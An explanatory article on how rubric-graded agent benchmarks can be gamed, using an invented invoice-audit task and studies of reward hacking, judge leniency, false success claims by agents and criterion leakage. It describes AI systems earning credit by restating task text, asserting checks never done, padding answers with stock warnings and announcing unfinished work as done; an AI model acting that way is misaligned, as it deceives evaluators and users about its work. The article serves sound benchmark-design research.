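# Preventing shortcut solutions in rubric-graded benchmarks for AI agents

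## How rubrics are used to grade AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as files, a browser or a terminal to work on a task over many steps. A benchmark for agents is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well agents do some kind of work. Each task has a working environment and a grading method. Earlier benchmarks for language models mostly compared a short answer with a label. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines success on an agent benchmark as completing a task from end to end. The result may be a written reply, a program, a set of edited files or a changed database.

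*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at the AI company Anthropic, names the parts of an agent evaluation. The agent receives a task, and the task text is everything the builders tell it about that task, including instructions and output format. Each attempt produces a trajectory, which is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and outputs, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A grader then scores the trajectory, the outcome or both. In the guide's example, a flight-booking agent ends its trajectory by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

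### From tests to rubrics

When a program can check the outcome, grading takes little effort and is repeatable. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, runs unit tests on the agent's code, and WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, relies largely on programmed checks. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* that this kind of grading makes benchmarks less realistic and open-ended. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) faced the same trade-off in *FrontierScience*, a benchmark that grades single answers to science questions and involves no agents. Each of their olympiad problems ends in a number, an expression or a short phrase that can be graded by simple comparison. They used ten-point rubrics for their research problems, which they designed to take a scientist at least three to five hours.

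Professional work rarely produces a single number as its answer. The tasks in *BankerToolBench* (2026) require the spreadsheets and slides used in a merger or buyout. Each task takes a junior banker about five hours, and two good bankers would produce different files. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about long research reports, since a question such as whether social media has done society more good than harm has many defensible answers. Human experts can compare such submissions in pairs, as they do in the benchmark GDPval. But a developer who wants to use the tasks to train a model as well as test it needs an automatic score for each submission to serve as the reward.

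A rubric is a list of criteria, with points or weights, and a judge (usually another language model) decides whether the submission meets each one. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls this an analytic rubric, as opposed to a holistic one, where the judge gives a single overall score. Scoring each criterion separately makes it less likely that a good impression on one will influence the others, and it lets benchmark builders see which criteria judges disagree about. Most agent benchmarks use yes-or-no criteria, but the number per task varies widely. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, averages about four and includes only what a complete answer must have. *BankerToolBench* averages 150, with weights from 1 for "nice to have" to 10 for critical.

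### An invented example: the invoice task

Consider an invented task. An agent gets a folder with 40 supplier invoices and the supply contract. The task text tells it to find out where the supplier has overcharged, to check prices against the contract's price cap, to look for duplicate invoices, and to write a short report with the total and a recommendation. The correct total is $4,180. Part of that comes from invoice 1147, which bills a second time for a delivery that the company has already paid for. The builders write this rubric:

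| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States the total overcharge of $4,180 | 3 |
| Names invoice 1147 as a duplicate | 2 |
| Says that prices were checked against the contract cap | 2 |
| Says that duplicates were looked for | 1 |
| Recommends disputing the overcharges | 2 |
| **Total** | **10** |

The rubric looks reasonable. It covers the result, the method and the advice, and a judge could mark every line without knowing any accounting.

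### What the judge sees

A judge reads at least the agent's final message and the criterion. Builders can also give it the files the agent produced, the state of the applications the agent used, the agent's trajectory, and a reference answer, which is a correct solution that the builders hold.

In APEX-Agents, the judge receives the task text, the agent's output, a log of the changes the agent made and one criterion. Vidgen and colleagues withhold the trajectory to reduce the risk that the judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, favours its own work, since it also competes on the leaderboard. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark of personal errands on a simulated desktop, instead gives its judge the agent's complete action history and every screenshot each time it grades a criterion. In *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, the judge is itself an agent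 that opens the finished files or looks inside the application.

Dücker and colleagues compared several grading systems with different access to evidence on 2,464 criteria from 24 *BankerToolBench* tasks, which practising bankers had already marked by hand. The error rate was 11.1% for a system that read the trajectory but could not open the files, 10.3% for one that read text extracted from the changed files, and 9.2% for the team's own system, Gandalf, an agent working inside the original environment. These differences are small, but on 396 criteria from personal-assistant tasks, the corresponding rates were 7.6%, 21.8% and 5.3%. Many of those criteria concern things like whether a message was sent, which extracted files record poorly. The systems also differ in other ways, so the gaps are only a rough measure of the effect of access.

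Access to the trajectory matters most when the agent may have faked the files. *WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 114 computer tasks that require both a visual desktop and a command line. Its judge inspects files, screenshots, logs and the trajectory, and gives a run zero if there is strong evidence of a shortcut, such as an invented screenshot or a hard-coded measurement. This audit lowered GPT-5.5's pass rate from 53.5% to 33.3%, a net loss of about 23 passes.

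Benchmark designers also decide whether to give the judge a reference answer. Koc and colleagues withhold it from their judge, while the *WeaveBench* judge can consult reference material. Withholding the answer has a limited effect because the criteria often contain it. Many of the banking criteria state the expected value, as does the $4,180 line in the invoice rubric.

### From marks to a score

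Sharma and colleagues give the usual formula. Let *w* be the weight of a criterion and *m* the judge's mark: 1 if the submission meets the criterion, 0 if it does not, and in their version 0.5 if it does so partly. For a rubric with *n* criteria,

> score = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose an agent does the invoice task honestly. It opens every invoice, compares each price with the cap and finds the duplicate, but it overlooks one overpriced line worth $220. Its report gives a total of $3,960, names invoice 1147, describes both checks and recommends disputing the charges. The agent loses 3 points for the wrong total but earns 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 7 points on the other four criteria, so its score is 7 ÷ 10, or 0.7.

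Weights can also be negative. A negative criterion describes a fault, and the judge marks it as met when the fault is present. Its weight is left out of the denominator, so the best possible score stays at 1. In an example from *ResearchRubrics*, a report on social media is graded on criteria worth +5, +3 and −4, the last for sweeping claims without citations. The report meets the +5 criterion, misses the +3 one and partly commits the fault, so it scores (5 + 0 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.375. If the judge can answer only yes or no, and a partly met criterion counts as unmet, the penalty disappears and the score rises to 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625.

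Penalties can exceed credits, and rubric designers handle the negative total differently. Rao and Callison-Burch limit scores to between 0 and 1, so a harmful submission can score the same as a blank one. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), a study that grades finished research answers, keeps negative totals, so a bad enough answer ranks below no answer. Negative criteria are usually a small part of the rubric. In *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, the median task has 43 criteria, and the median number of penalties is 3.

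Many benchmarks then convert the marks into a pass or a fail, and the passing rule can matter as much as the weights. The honest invoice report, at 0.7, would pass under the *FrontierScience* rule, which counts seven points out of ten as a success. It would fail under the 0.8 threshold that Li and colleagues require, and in APEX-Agents and ShellBench, where a submission must meet every criterion to pass. Under that rule, the best agent in APEX-Agents passed 24.0% of tasks, although it met 39.5% of the criteria on average.

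All-or-nothing grading can make results easy to misread. In one ShellBench task, the agent had to pick a restaurant from conflicting records and name the files that supported its choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant, but only 220 passed, and 518 failed only because they didn't name the required sources. Those failures were fair because the request had asked for the sources, but the 26% pass rate alone doesn't show that the agents nearly always picked the right restaurant.

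Passing a rubric doesn't show that the whole submission is correct. In *FinancialAuditBench*, agents complete audit spreadsheets from a company's records, and the rubric makes about ten checks per spreadsheet. Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) warn that a spreadsheet can pass with errors the rubric doesn't check for.

### Five points for no work

Suppose a different agent gets the invoice task and opens nothing. It hands in two sentences: "Invoice prices were checked against the contract cap, and duplicates were looked for. The company should dispute the overcharges." The report gives no total and names no invoice, so it loses the first 5 points. It earns the last 5 because it says prices were checked (2) and duplicates were looked for (1), and recommends a dispute (2). It scores 0.5, while the agent that read all 40 invoices scores 0.7.

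The judge has made no mistake here, because these three criteria require only that the report include certain statements, and it does. In other cases, judges do make mistakes that favour this kind of report. Showing the judge the trajectory would not change the marks here if the judge applied the criteria as written. The agent did not need to see the rubric, because both checks and the request for a recommendation appear in the task text.

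A penalty could even make the problem worse. If the builders added a criterion worth −2 for listing a correct invoice as an overcharge, the honest agent would risk 2 points with every invoice it named. One false alarm would lower its score to (7 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5, the same as the agent that named none.

A shortcut is a way to earn points without doing the work that the points are meant to measure. Shortcuts can violate the two conditions behind Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for people who build or use agent benchmarks. A score is evidence of ability only when both conditions hold. Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that an agent with a positive grade actually succeeded.

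The two-sentence report violates outcome validity because it earns half the points without anyone having done the audit. Copying a finished answer violates task validity instead. If the builders carelessly leave a colleague's finished summary in the folder, an agent can copy the total and the duplicate from it. The agent's report is then correct, and the judge is right to give credit for both items, but the task was not built to measure the ability to find a file.

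Real benchmarks have failed in both ways. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, stored its test files where agents could overwrite them, so an agent could score 100% without solving any task. In the airline part of τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks are intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes, and the grader counts an untouched database as success. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o did. The two conditions are not always easy to separate. Zhu and colleagues use the do-nothing agent to illustrate task validity but list the flaw under their checks for outcome validity.

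They found task validity problems in seven of the ten benchmarks they assessed, and outcome validity problems also in seven. The ten benchmarks relied on tests, matching and other programmed checks, and only WebArena used a language model as a judge, for part of its grading. The counts therefore show how easily agent benchmarks go wrong, but are only weak evidence about rubrics in particular.

Two existing invoice tasks give more weight to things an agent cannot simply assert. In one task from *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a model builds an agent that screens supplier invoices against agreed terms, and 80% of the score depends on whether that agent's decisions on 60 invoices are correct. A judge assesses only the stated reasons, which account for the remaining 20%. In *Skill2Env* (2026), a rubric for a memo on invoices that exceed contract limits reserves some credit for citing the specific invoice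 lines, contract clauses and payments behind each finding.

All-or-nothing grading would fail the two-sentence report on the invoice task, but the rubric would still be flawed. An agent could copy the total and the duplicate from the stray summary, add the same two sentences, and score 10 out of 10 without checking any invoices.

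## Why judges credit wording instead of work

The judge made no mistakes in giving the two-sentence invoice report five points, but an agent can also gain points from a judge's mistake. Suppose another agent writes that "some invoices appear to repeat earlier ones", and the judge marks the criterion "Names invoice 1147 as a duplicate" as met. The agent receives 2 points even though its report names no invoice.

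Judge errors and rubric gaps are separate faults that need different remedies. A judge error occurs when the judge marks an unmet criterion as met. (Judges also wrongly deny credit, but that doesn't create a shortcut.) A rubric gap occurs when the criteria leave out something that matters, so a poor submission can meet all of them. In the scoring formula, a judge error puts the wrong value in *m*, while a rubric gap makes the score misleading even though every *m* is correct. Benchmark builders can reduce judge errors by using a better judge, but even a perfect judge cannot make up for a missing criterion.

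### Training against a fallible judge

The most detailed evidence on both faults comes from model training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer medical and science questions, using rubric scores as the reward. A model wrote several answers to each question, a judge scored them against the question's rubric, and the training algorithm made answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This training risks reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the scoring method instead of giving better answers. Each answer was a single response written without tools or files, so this evidence does not come from an agent benchmark.

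The team's main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They trained it four times, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two subjects, medicine and science. A panel of three still stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its marks weren't used in training. On answers from the model before this training, the strong judge disagreed with the panel's majority on about 8% of criteria. The weak judge disagreed on 17% in medicine and 24% in science, mostly because it was too generous. In science, it gave credit that the majority refused on 19.8% of criteria, and refused credit that the majority gave on 4.4%.

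Every 25 training steps, the team tested the model on the same 300 questions per subject and looked for new credits. A new credit is a criterion that the training judge marks as met now but marked as unmet 25 steps earlier. The team counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel judges rejected it. The exploitation rate is the wrong share of the new credit, by weight:

> exploitation rate = (sum of *w* × *N* × *J*) ÷ (sum of *w* × *N*)

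Here *w* is the criterion's weight, *N* is 1 for a new credit and 0 otherwise, and *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects the criterion and 0 otherwise. Suppose an answer gains credit for three criteria worth 3, 2 and 1 points, and the whole panel rejects the last two. The rate is (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.5. If one judge on the panel accepts the 2-point criterion, the rate drops to 1 ÷ 6, or about 0.17.

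Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The weak judge's scores climbed steeply, while the panel's scores for the same answers rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. These rates cover only new credits, so they don't show what share of all credit was wrong. The team repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, like the 7-billion-parameter model's.

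The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks per subject, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights "met" and "unmet" marks equally and equals 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored within that range, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Some of the 15–28% under the strong judge may therefore reflect the panel's own mistakes.

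The evidence against the weak judge is more solid, because its macro-F1 was lower (76.3 and 74.5) and the model trained under it also declined on an outside benchmark. On that benchmark, HealthBench, which uses medical conversations and physician-written rubrics, the model's score peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%. The model trained under the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed near that score.

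Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a sharper version of the same pattern. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same answers to a harder set of HealthBench questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness can't explain this, because the two scores would have kept moving together. When the judges disagreed, the training judge was almost always the more lenient one. At step 600, it refused credit that the stronger judge gave on at most 3.1% of criteria. In the science runs, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

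### Three kinds of judge error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases from their four runs in which the training judge wrongly gave credit. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence about the requirement the training judge had failed to enforce. A smaller model then sorted the cases into three types, which were about equally common. This table shows examples from the invoice task in which the judge wrongly gives credit, with the first criterion expanded for illustration.

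| Type of error | Share of cases | Criterion | What the report says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met compound criterion | 36.0% | Names invoice 1147 as a duplicate and identifies the earlier invoice for the same delivery | "Invoice 1147 is a duplicate." |
| Implied content taken as stated | 34.6% | Recommends disputing the overcharges | "The supplier has broken the contract, and the company has lost money." |
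| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | Says that prices were checked against the contract cap | "Prices were checked against last year's invoices." |

When a criterion has several parts, the judge can accept a submission that meets only some of them. Usually the criterion requires two things and the answer has one, a pattern that accounts for 32.9% of all cases. The grading prompt included a rule to mark a criterion as unmet if any part was missing, except where the criterion only gave examples, as in "such as" or "including". Such a rule is evidently not enough to prevent the error. Marking one criterion at a time may not help much either. When the team tried that on the medical answers that experts had marked, agreement with the experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

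A judge that treats implied content as stated fills in what the writer left out. A sympathetic human reader might do the same, since a report that says the supplier broke the contract probably favours a dispute. In about half of these cases, the report left out the required claim altogether. In the rest, it made the claim but left out the reason, contrast or qualification that the criterion required. For example, a report might call invoice 1147 a duplicate without explaining why, when the criterion required an explanation.

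In imprecise matching, the judge accepts a statement that is on the right subject but doesn't meet the criterion. It may accept a related idea, such as last year's prices instead of the contract cap. More often, it accepts anything on the topic, such as "some invoices appear to repeat earlier ones". These topic matches made up 21.1% of all cases. They are probably the easiest errors for an agent to benefit from without doing the work, because it can stay on topic by reusing words from the task text.

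The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. The mix also changed little during training, so the model seems to have triggered the judge's existing types of error more often without producing new types. Builders can therefore look for these three types before anyone trains a model against their benchmark, and can word their criteria to leave less room for them. The exact shares are less reliable because language models both explained and sorted the errors.

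### Poor answers that meet the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for rubric gaps in the medical run with the strong judge, where judge errors were least common. They compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the panel of three models judged by the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. The same panel then rated each answer without a rubric, on five qualities and overall, from 1 to 7, and preferred the original model on 78.4% of questions. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the panel favoured the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it.

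In the ratings without a rubric, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80. The overall rating dropped by about one point, to 3.89. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The team traces this to the kind of criteria in the rubrics. A presence-based criterion gives credit when the answer contains something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. An absence-based criterion gives credit when the answer is free of something, such as errors or invented details. Rubric writers can list the facts that an answer should include far more easily than all the ways in which it could mislead. Of the total weight in the medical rubrics, 90.2% was on presence-based criteria and 8.6% on absence-based ones. Training raised the share of presence-based credit that the model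 earned from 27.6% to 42.5%, while absence-based credit slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The size of the gain varied with the type of criterion:

| What the criterion checks | Share of rubric weight | Credit earned by original model | Credit earned by trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of a safety warning or disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
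| Specific factual statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Absence of factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence of specified unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The biggest gain was on safety warnings, which a model can satisfy by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor, and the next biggest was on topic mentions. Specific factual statements improved much less, presumably because the model has to know the fact. This difference also matters for agent benchmarks. All five criteria in the invoice rubric are presence-based, but an agent has to find the $4,180 total somewhere before it can state it, while it can say it looked for duplicates without having looked. The share of presence-based criteria is therefore only a rough warning sign, and builders also need to ask what an agent must do before it can write the required words.

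The 78.4% figure may be higher than it would be with neutral readers, because the judges without a rubric were told to count false claims and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That instruction favours the original model's short answers. It doesn't account for the whole result, because in a separate count of factual claims, the number of incorrect ones also rose as training went on. It is less certain that presence-based criteria explain the problem, since the team did not retrain the model on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the problem shrank.

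They repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, but the results were inconclusive. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on absence-based criteria. Among its questions where both the rubric and the other judges had a clear winner, the rubric favoured the trained model against the other judges' preference on only 33%, compared with 70% in the original comparison. But the judges without a rubric also recorded a smaller decline on HealthBench, of 0.24 points overall, which the HealthBench rubrics cannot have caused.

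Replacing the weak judge with the strong one reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science, as rated by GPT-5.4 alone. But even in the most favourable of the four runs, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

### Planting a preference in the judge

In ordinary training nobody knows the true quality of each answer, so researchers have trouble telling when a model starts to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a preference of their own. Their test environment, CHERRL, treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. During training, the model receives

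> training score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × *b*

where *b* is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer, and 0 if it does not. The feature was one of four things: particular words, a warm tone, a fixed format or self-praise. Because the team recorded the ordinary score and the bonus separately, they could see which of them the model was improving. The ordinary score stood in for true quality, although it came from a language model with biases of its own.

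The team trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on single answers from two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and HealthBench. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which two things had happened. The training score had pulled away from the ordinary score, and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings:

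| Planted preference | Start on VerInstruct (training step) | Start on HealthBench (training step) |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Warm tone | No hacking | 68 |
| Fixed format | 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The team suspects that the two missing cases would have needed longer training, because those features are rare in answers to that kind of question. For the other six, the team compared how often the feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. Self-praise was less common in good answers, with an odds ratio of 0.53 on VerInstruct and 0.57 on HealthBench, and the model took it up late. The features it took up earliest were about as common in good answers as in poor ones (odds ratios close to 1). This is likely because training on good answers also strengthens whatever tends to appear with them. Six cases is a small sample, but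 the order in which the model took up the features within each dataset stayed the same when the team changed the size of the bonus.

An agent's report can include a description of method whether the agent did the work or took a shortcut. An honest auditor writes that prices were checked against the cap, so a judge that gives credit for this sentence will seem reliable as long as most of the reports it reads are honest.

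All of the planted preferences lowered the quality that training was supposed to improve. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a planted preference. It scored 44.4 when the planted preference was for particular words, 43.2 when it was for a warm tone, and 36.1 when it was for self-praise, which is worse than before training. The models trained on VerInstruct also did worse on a separate test of instruction-following, where the self-praising model fell from 31.7 to 23.7.

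The damage did not show up on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, ahead of both the original model (10.3) and the one trained without a planted preference (8.5). Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may share some of the preferences that the model had learned to exploit. A flat bonus for one phrase is much cruder than the biases of a real judge, so the step numbers are weak evidence of how fast hacking would develop elsewhere.

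### From trained models to tested agents

All three training studies used fairly small models and single written answers. An agent taking a benchmark has usually had no training against that benchmark's judge, so the climb from 39% to 65% doesn't predict what builders will see. The judge's errors are more likely to carry over to benchmarks, because the weak judge gave unearned credit on 10–20% of criteria before training began, and a judge that compares an agent's report with a list of criteria is doing the same job.

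Developers also use rubric scores to train agents, and a model that has learned to write long answers full of warnings may keep doing so on a new task. Yang and colleagues found that over-credited answers persisted on questions from a benchmark outside the training data. Those were single answers, so extending the finding to agents is still an inference.

Studies of agent judges have similar findings, although most ask the judge for one verdict on a whole run instead of a mark for each criterion. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested six judging methods with five models on 931 human-labeled runs by agents operating phone apps. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. The team also examined runs that at least four of five methods misjudged.

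With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the judge, there were 78 such runs, and 71 of them were failed runs that the judges passed. In 27 of these, the judges accepted partial completion; in another 27, they overlooked a constraint, such as the requirement that a car park be the nearest one; and in the other 17, they accepted a screen that merely looked right. These errors resemble the partly met criteria and imprecise matches that Mahmoud and colleagues found. With GPT-5-mini, however, 30 of the 48 shared errors were successful runs that the judges failed. Leniency depends on the judge model, so builders can't assume that every judge errs in the agent's favour.

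Agents also report on their own work, and these reports can be false. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database. Advani then tested how well five judge models could tell these false successes from real ones in a sample of transcripts. The best AUROC was 0.64, meaning a 64% chance that the judge found a random false success more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. A simple classifier trained on word frequencies in labelled runs reached about 0.83 on new tasks, so the transcripts held clues that the judges weren't using.

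Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. Among failed runs, Advani found that three judges rated completeness 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent claimed success than when it admitted failure. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest closing messages in a confident style changed roughly 20–25% of verdicts. Giving the judges the benchmark's full task specification did not help (the best AUROC was then 0.63). The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are weaker than current models, and they read transcripts but could not open the database. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to how a current judge with direct access to the evidence would perform.

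*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found a similar weakness in judges of web agents, which passed more failed runs when researchers rewrote the agent's stated reasoning and left its actions unchanged. Even so, builders don't always need to hide an agent's reasoning from the judge. In one comparison by Wang, Gu and colleagues, showing it to the judge alongside three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 87.3% to 88.9% and made no difference to Qwen's. The danger is that a judge will accept the reasoning as proof without checking it against the agent's actions and their results.

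Better instructions for the judge may help a little. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for developing judging criteria automatically from runs with known outcomes. On τ-bench, with a small model as the judge, the share of failed runs that the judge passed fell from 17.3% to 11.5%, a difference of only three runs.

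A benchmark can also miss faults in how an agent works even when no language model does the grading. The standard τ-bench grade depends on the final state of the database. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) added a check on whether the agent had followed the required procedure. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%. These adjusted rates are approximate because the check relies on a language-model judge, which was right in 89% of 150 assessments reviewed by hand. But errors at that rate could not account for the whole drop, at least for the Mistral model.

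Some agent benchmarks also use presence-based criteria. In ShellBench, Koc and colleagues use 87 criteria across 77 tasks to check that the answer names the files the agent used. The file names help a reader verify the answer, but an agent could name a plausible file from the folder without opening it. ShellBench's all-or-nothing grading limits the harm, because the right file name cannot make up for a wrong answer. Under a rubric that adds up points, such as the invoice rubric, the agent would keep the points for the file name even if its answer were wrong.

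## How task text gives away the grading criteria

Criterion leakage occurs when a reader can infer a criterion's content from the task text alone. In ShellBench, for example, the task text includes a request for file names, so an agent can infer that naming a plausible file can earn a point. Some leakage is fair, because a rubric shouldn't take off points for leaving out things that nobody requested. But an agent can also use leakage to work out what to claim. A restatement pass is a criterion that the judge marks as met because the submission repeats or paraphrases the task text. The two-sentence invoice report scored 0.5 largely through restatement passes.

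### How criteria end up in the task text

Task text can leak the grading criteria when one author writes both from the same notes. The notes for the invoice task might read "compare prices with the cap, look for duplicates, dispute whatever is wrong", and the author turns these first into instructions and later into criteria. Automated methods can make the same mistake. In *PaperGym*, a dataset of research-planning questions with rubrics, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier pipelines that turn scientific papers into such questions. These pipelines often take the question and the criteria from the same content, so the criteria frequently repeat the question.

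Some rubric writers turn instructions into criteria on purpose. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) presents a method in which a language model writes rubrics for single answers. In a step called prompt coverage, the model splits the task text into requirements and checks whether the rubric covers each one. It then writes a new criterion for any requirement the rubric doesn't fully cover. This is a sensible way to penalise answers that ignore part of a request, but every criterion it adds comes from the task text.

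Rubricon later removes weak criteria using two tests. The first subtracts a weaker model's pass rate from a stronger model's and removes a criterion if the result is below −0.10. This test can't catch a criterion that anyone can meet by restating the task text. If both models always pass it, the difference is 0 and the criterion stays. In the second test, which suits this problem better, a language model looks for criteria that an evasive or weak answer could meet, and Tkachenko and colleagues remove those too.

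Builders can also leak grading criteria when they try to help agents. Suppose every agent fails the invoice task in a trial run because none thinks to check for duplicates. The builders may decide the task is unclear and add "remember to look for duplicate invoices". The task is now easier, but the agent no longer has to think of that check itself.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses 223 professional tasks to test whether a model notices what kind of problem it faces, for example that a buyer's tight deadline shows how much the buyer values a company. An instruction to consider the other side's motives would give that away, so Maloo tried to keep hints about the type of problem out of the task text.

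Maloo nevertheless found leaks in the files that came with the tasks. One contract file described certain terms as "Surprisingly loose", and a deal file already included the price multiple that the model was supposed to calculate. Another file sorted suspicious transactions into high-confidence and low-confidence patterns. Maloo replaced these comments and calculations with raw data, and also rewrote lines in which words such as "notably" drew the reader's attention. Builders who compare the rubric only with the task text would miss leaks like these.

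### Test-wiseness in human exams

Researchers have long studied a similar problem in exams for people. *The Relationships between Test-Wiseness* traces the idea of test-wiseness to Thorndike in 1951. Millman, Bishop and Ebel defined it in 1965 as the capacity to use the features and format of a test to get a high score. A test-wise student can answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject.

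Using the same word or phrase in a multiple-choice question and its correct answer is a classic cue that is close to criterion leakage. *A practical discussion to avoid common pitfalls when constructing multiple choice questions* warns examiners against it. *Assessing the Test-Wiseness of health science students* (1985) measured how well 39 new medical students could use six kinds of cue, including this one. The students averaged about 65% on questions written to test that skill.

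*The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* found at least one flaw in 71% of 1,925 exam questions written by 50 faculty members. Not all of these flaws give away the answer, but the correct option was the longest in about a fifth of the multiple-choice questions.

However, the effect of a cue is hard to predict. *Examining the impact of specific types of item-writing flaws on student performance* (Pham, Besanko and colleagues, 2018) gave 263 medical students a mock exam in which each student saw flawed versions of half the questions and unflawed versions of the rest. The average score rose from 62% to 66% when the correct option was the longest, and from 63% to 71% when it contained a term named after a person. But only four of the team's ten predictions were correct. Negatively phrased questions, which the team expected to lower scores, raised them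 from 50% to 61%. The study didn't test repeated wording, but its results are a good reason to measure how a giveaway affects scores instead of assuming the effect.

Essay exams have a rule against restating the prompt. ETS's scoring guide for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, assigns a score of 0 to an essay that "merely copies the topic".

### Measuring leakage

The leakage rate is the share of criteria that a reader can infer from the task text alone:

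> leakage rate = number of criteria inferable from the task text ÷ total number of criteria

Wang, Lu and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to measure how often questions give away their grading criteria. In a single call per question, they gave the model the question and its full list of criteria, but no reference answer or submissions. They prompted it to decide whether each criterion "can be directly inferred from the question alone" and to reply with only "Yes" or "No" for each, on separate lines. The leakage rate is the share of "Yes" replies.

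The team applied this method to eight datasets:

| Dataset | Content | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k | Research plans, for training | 3.73% |
| PaperGym-Innov | Research plans, test of methods | 4.71% |
| PaperGym-Design | Research plans, test of experiments | 4.97% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 11.90% |
| RubricHub Science | Science questions | 17.39% |
| ResearchQA | Questions about research in many fields | 19.22% |
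| ResearchPlanGen-ML | Research plans in machine learning | 31.29% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv | Research plans from scientific papers | 34.10% |

The three PaperGym datasets, which take the question and the reference answer from different parts of each paper, have the lowest rates. ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv has about nine times the rate of PaperGym-20k. All eight datasets grade single written answers, so the table gives no typical rate for agent benchmarks, but the method would work on any benchmark with a task text and a rubric.

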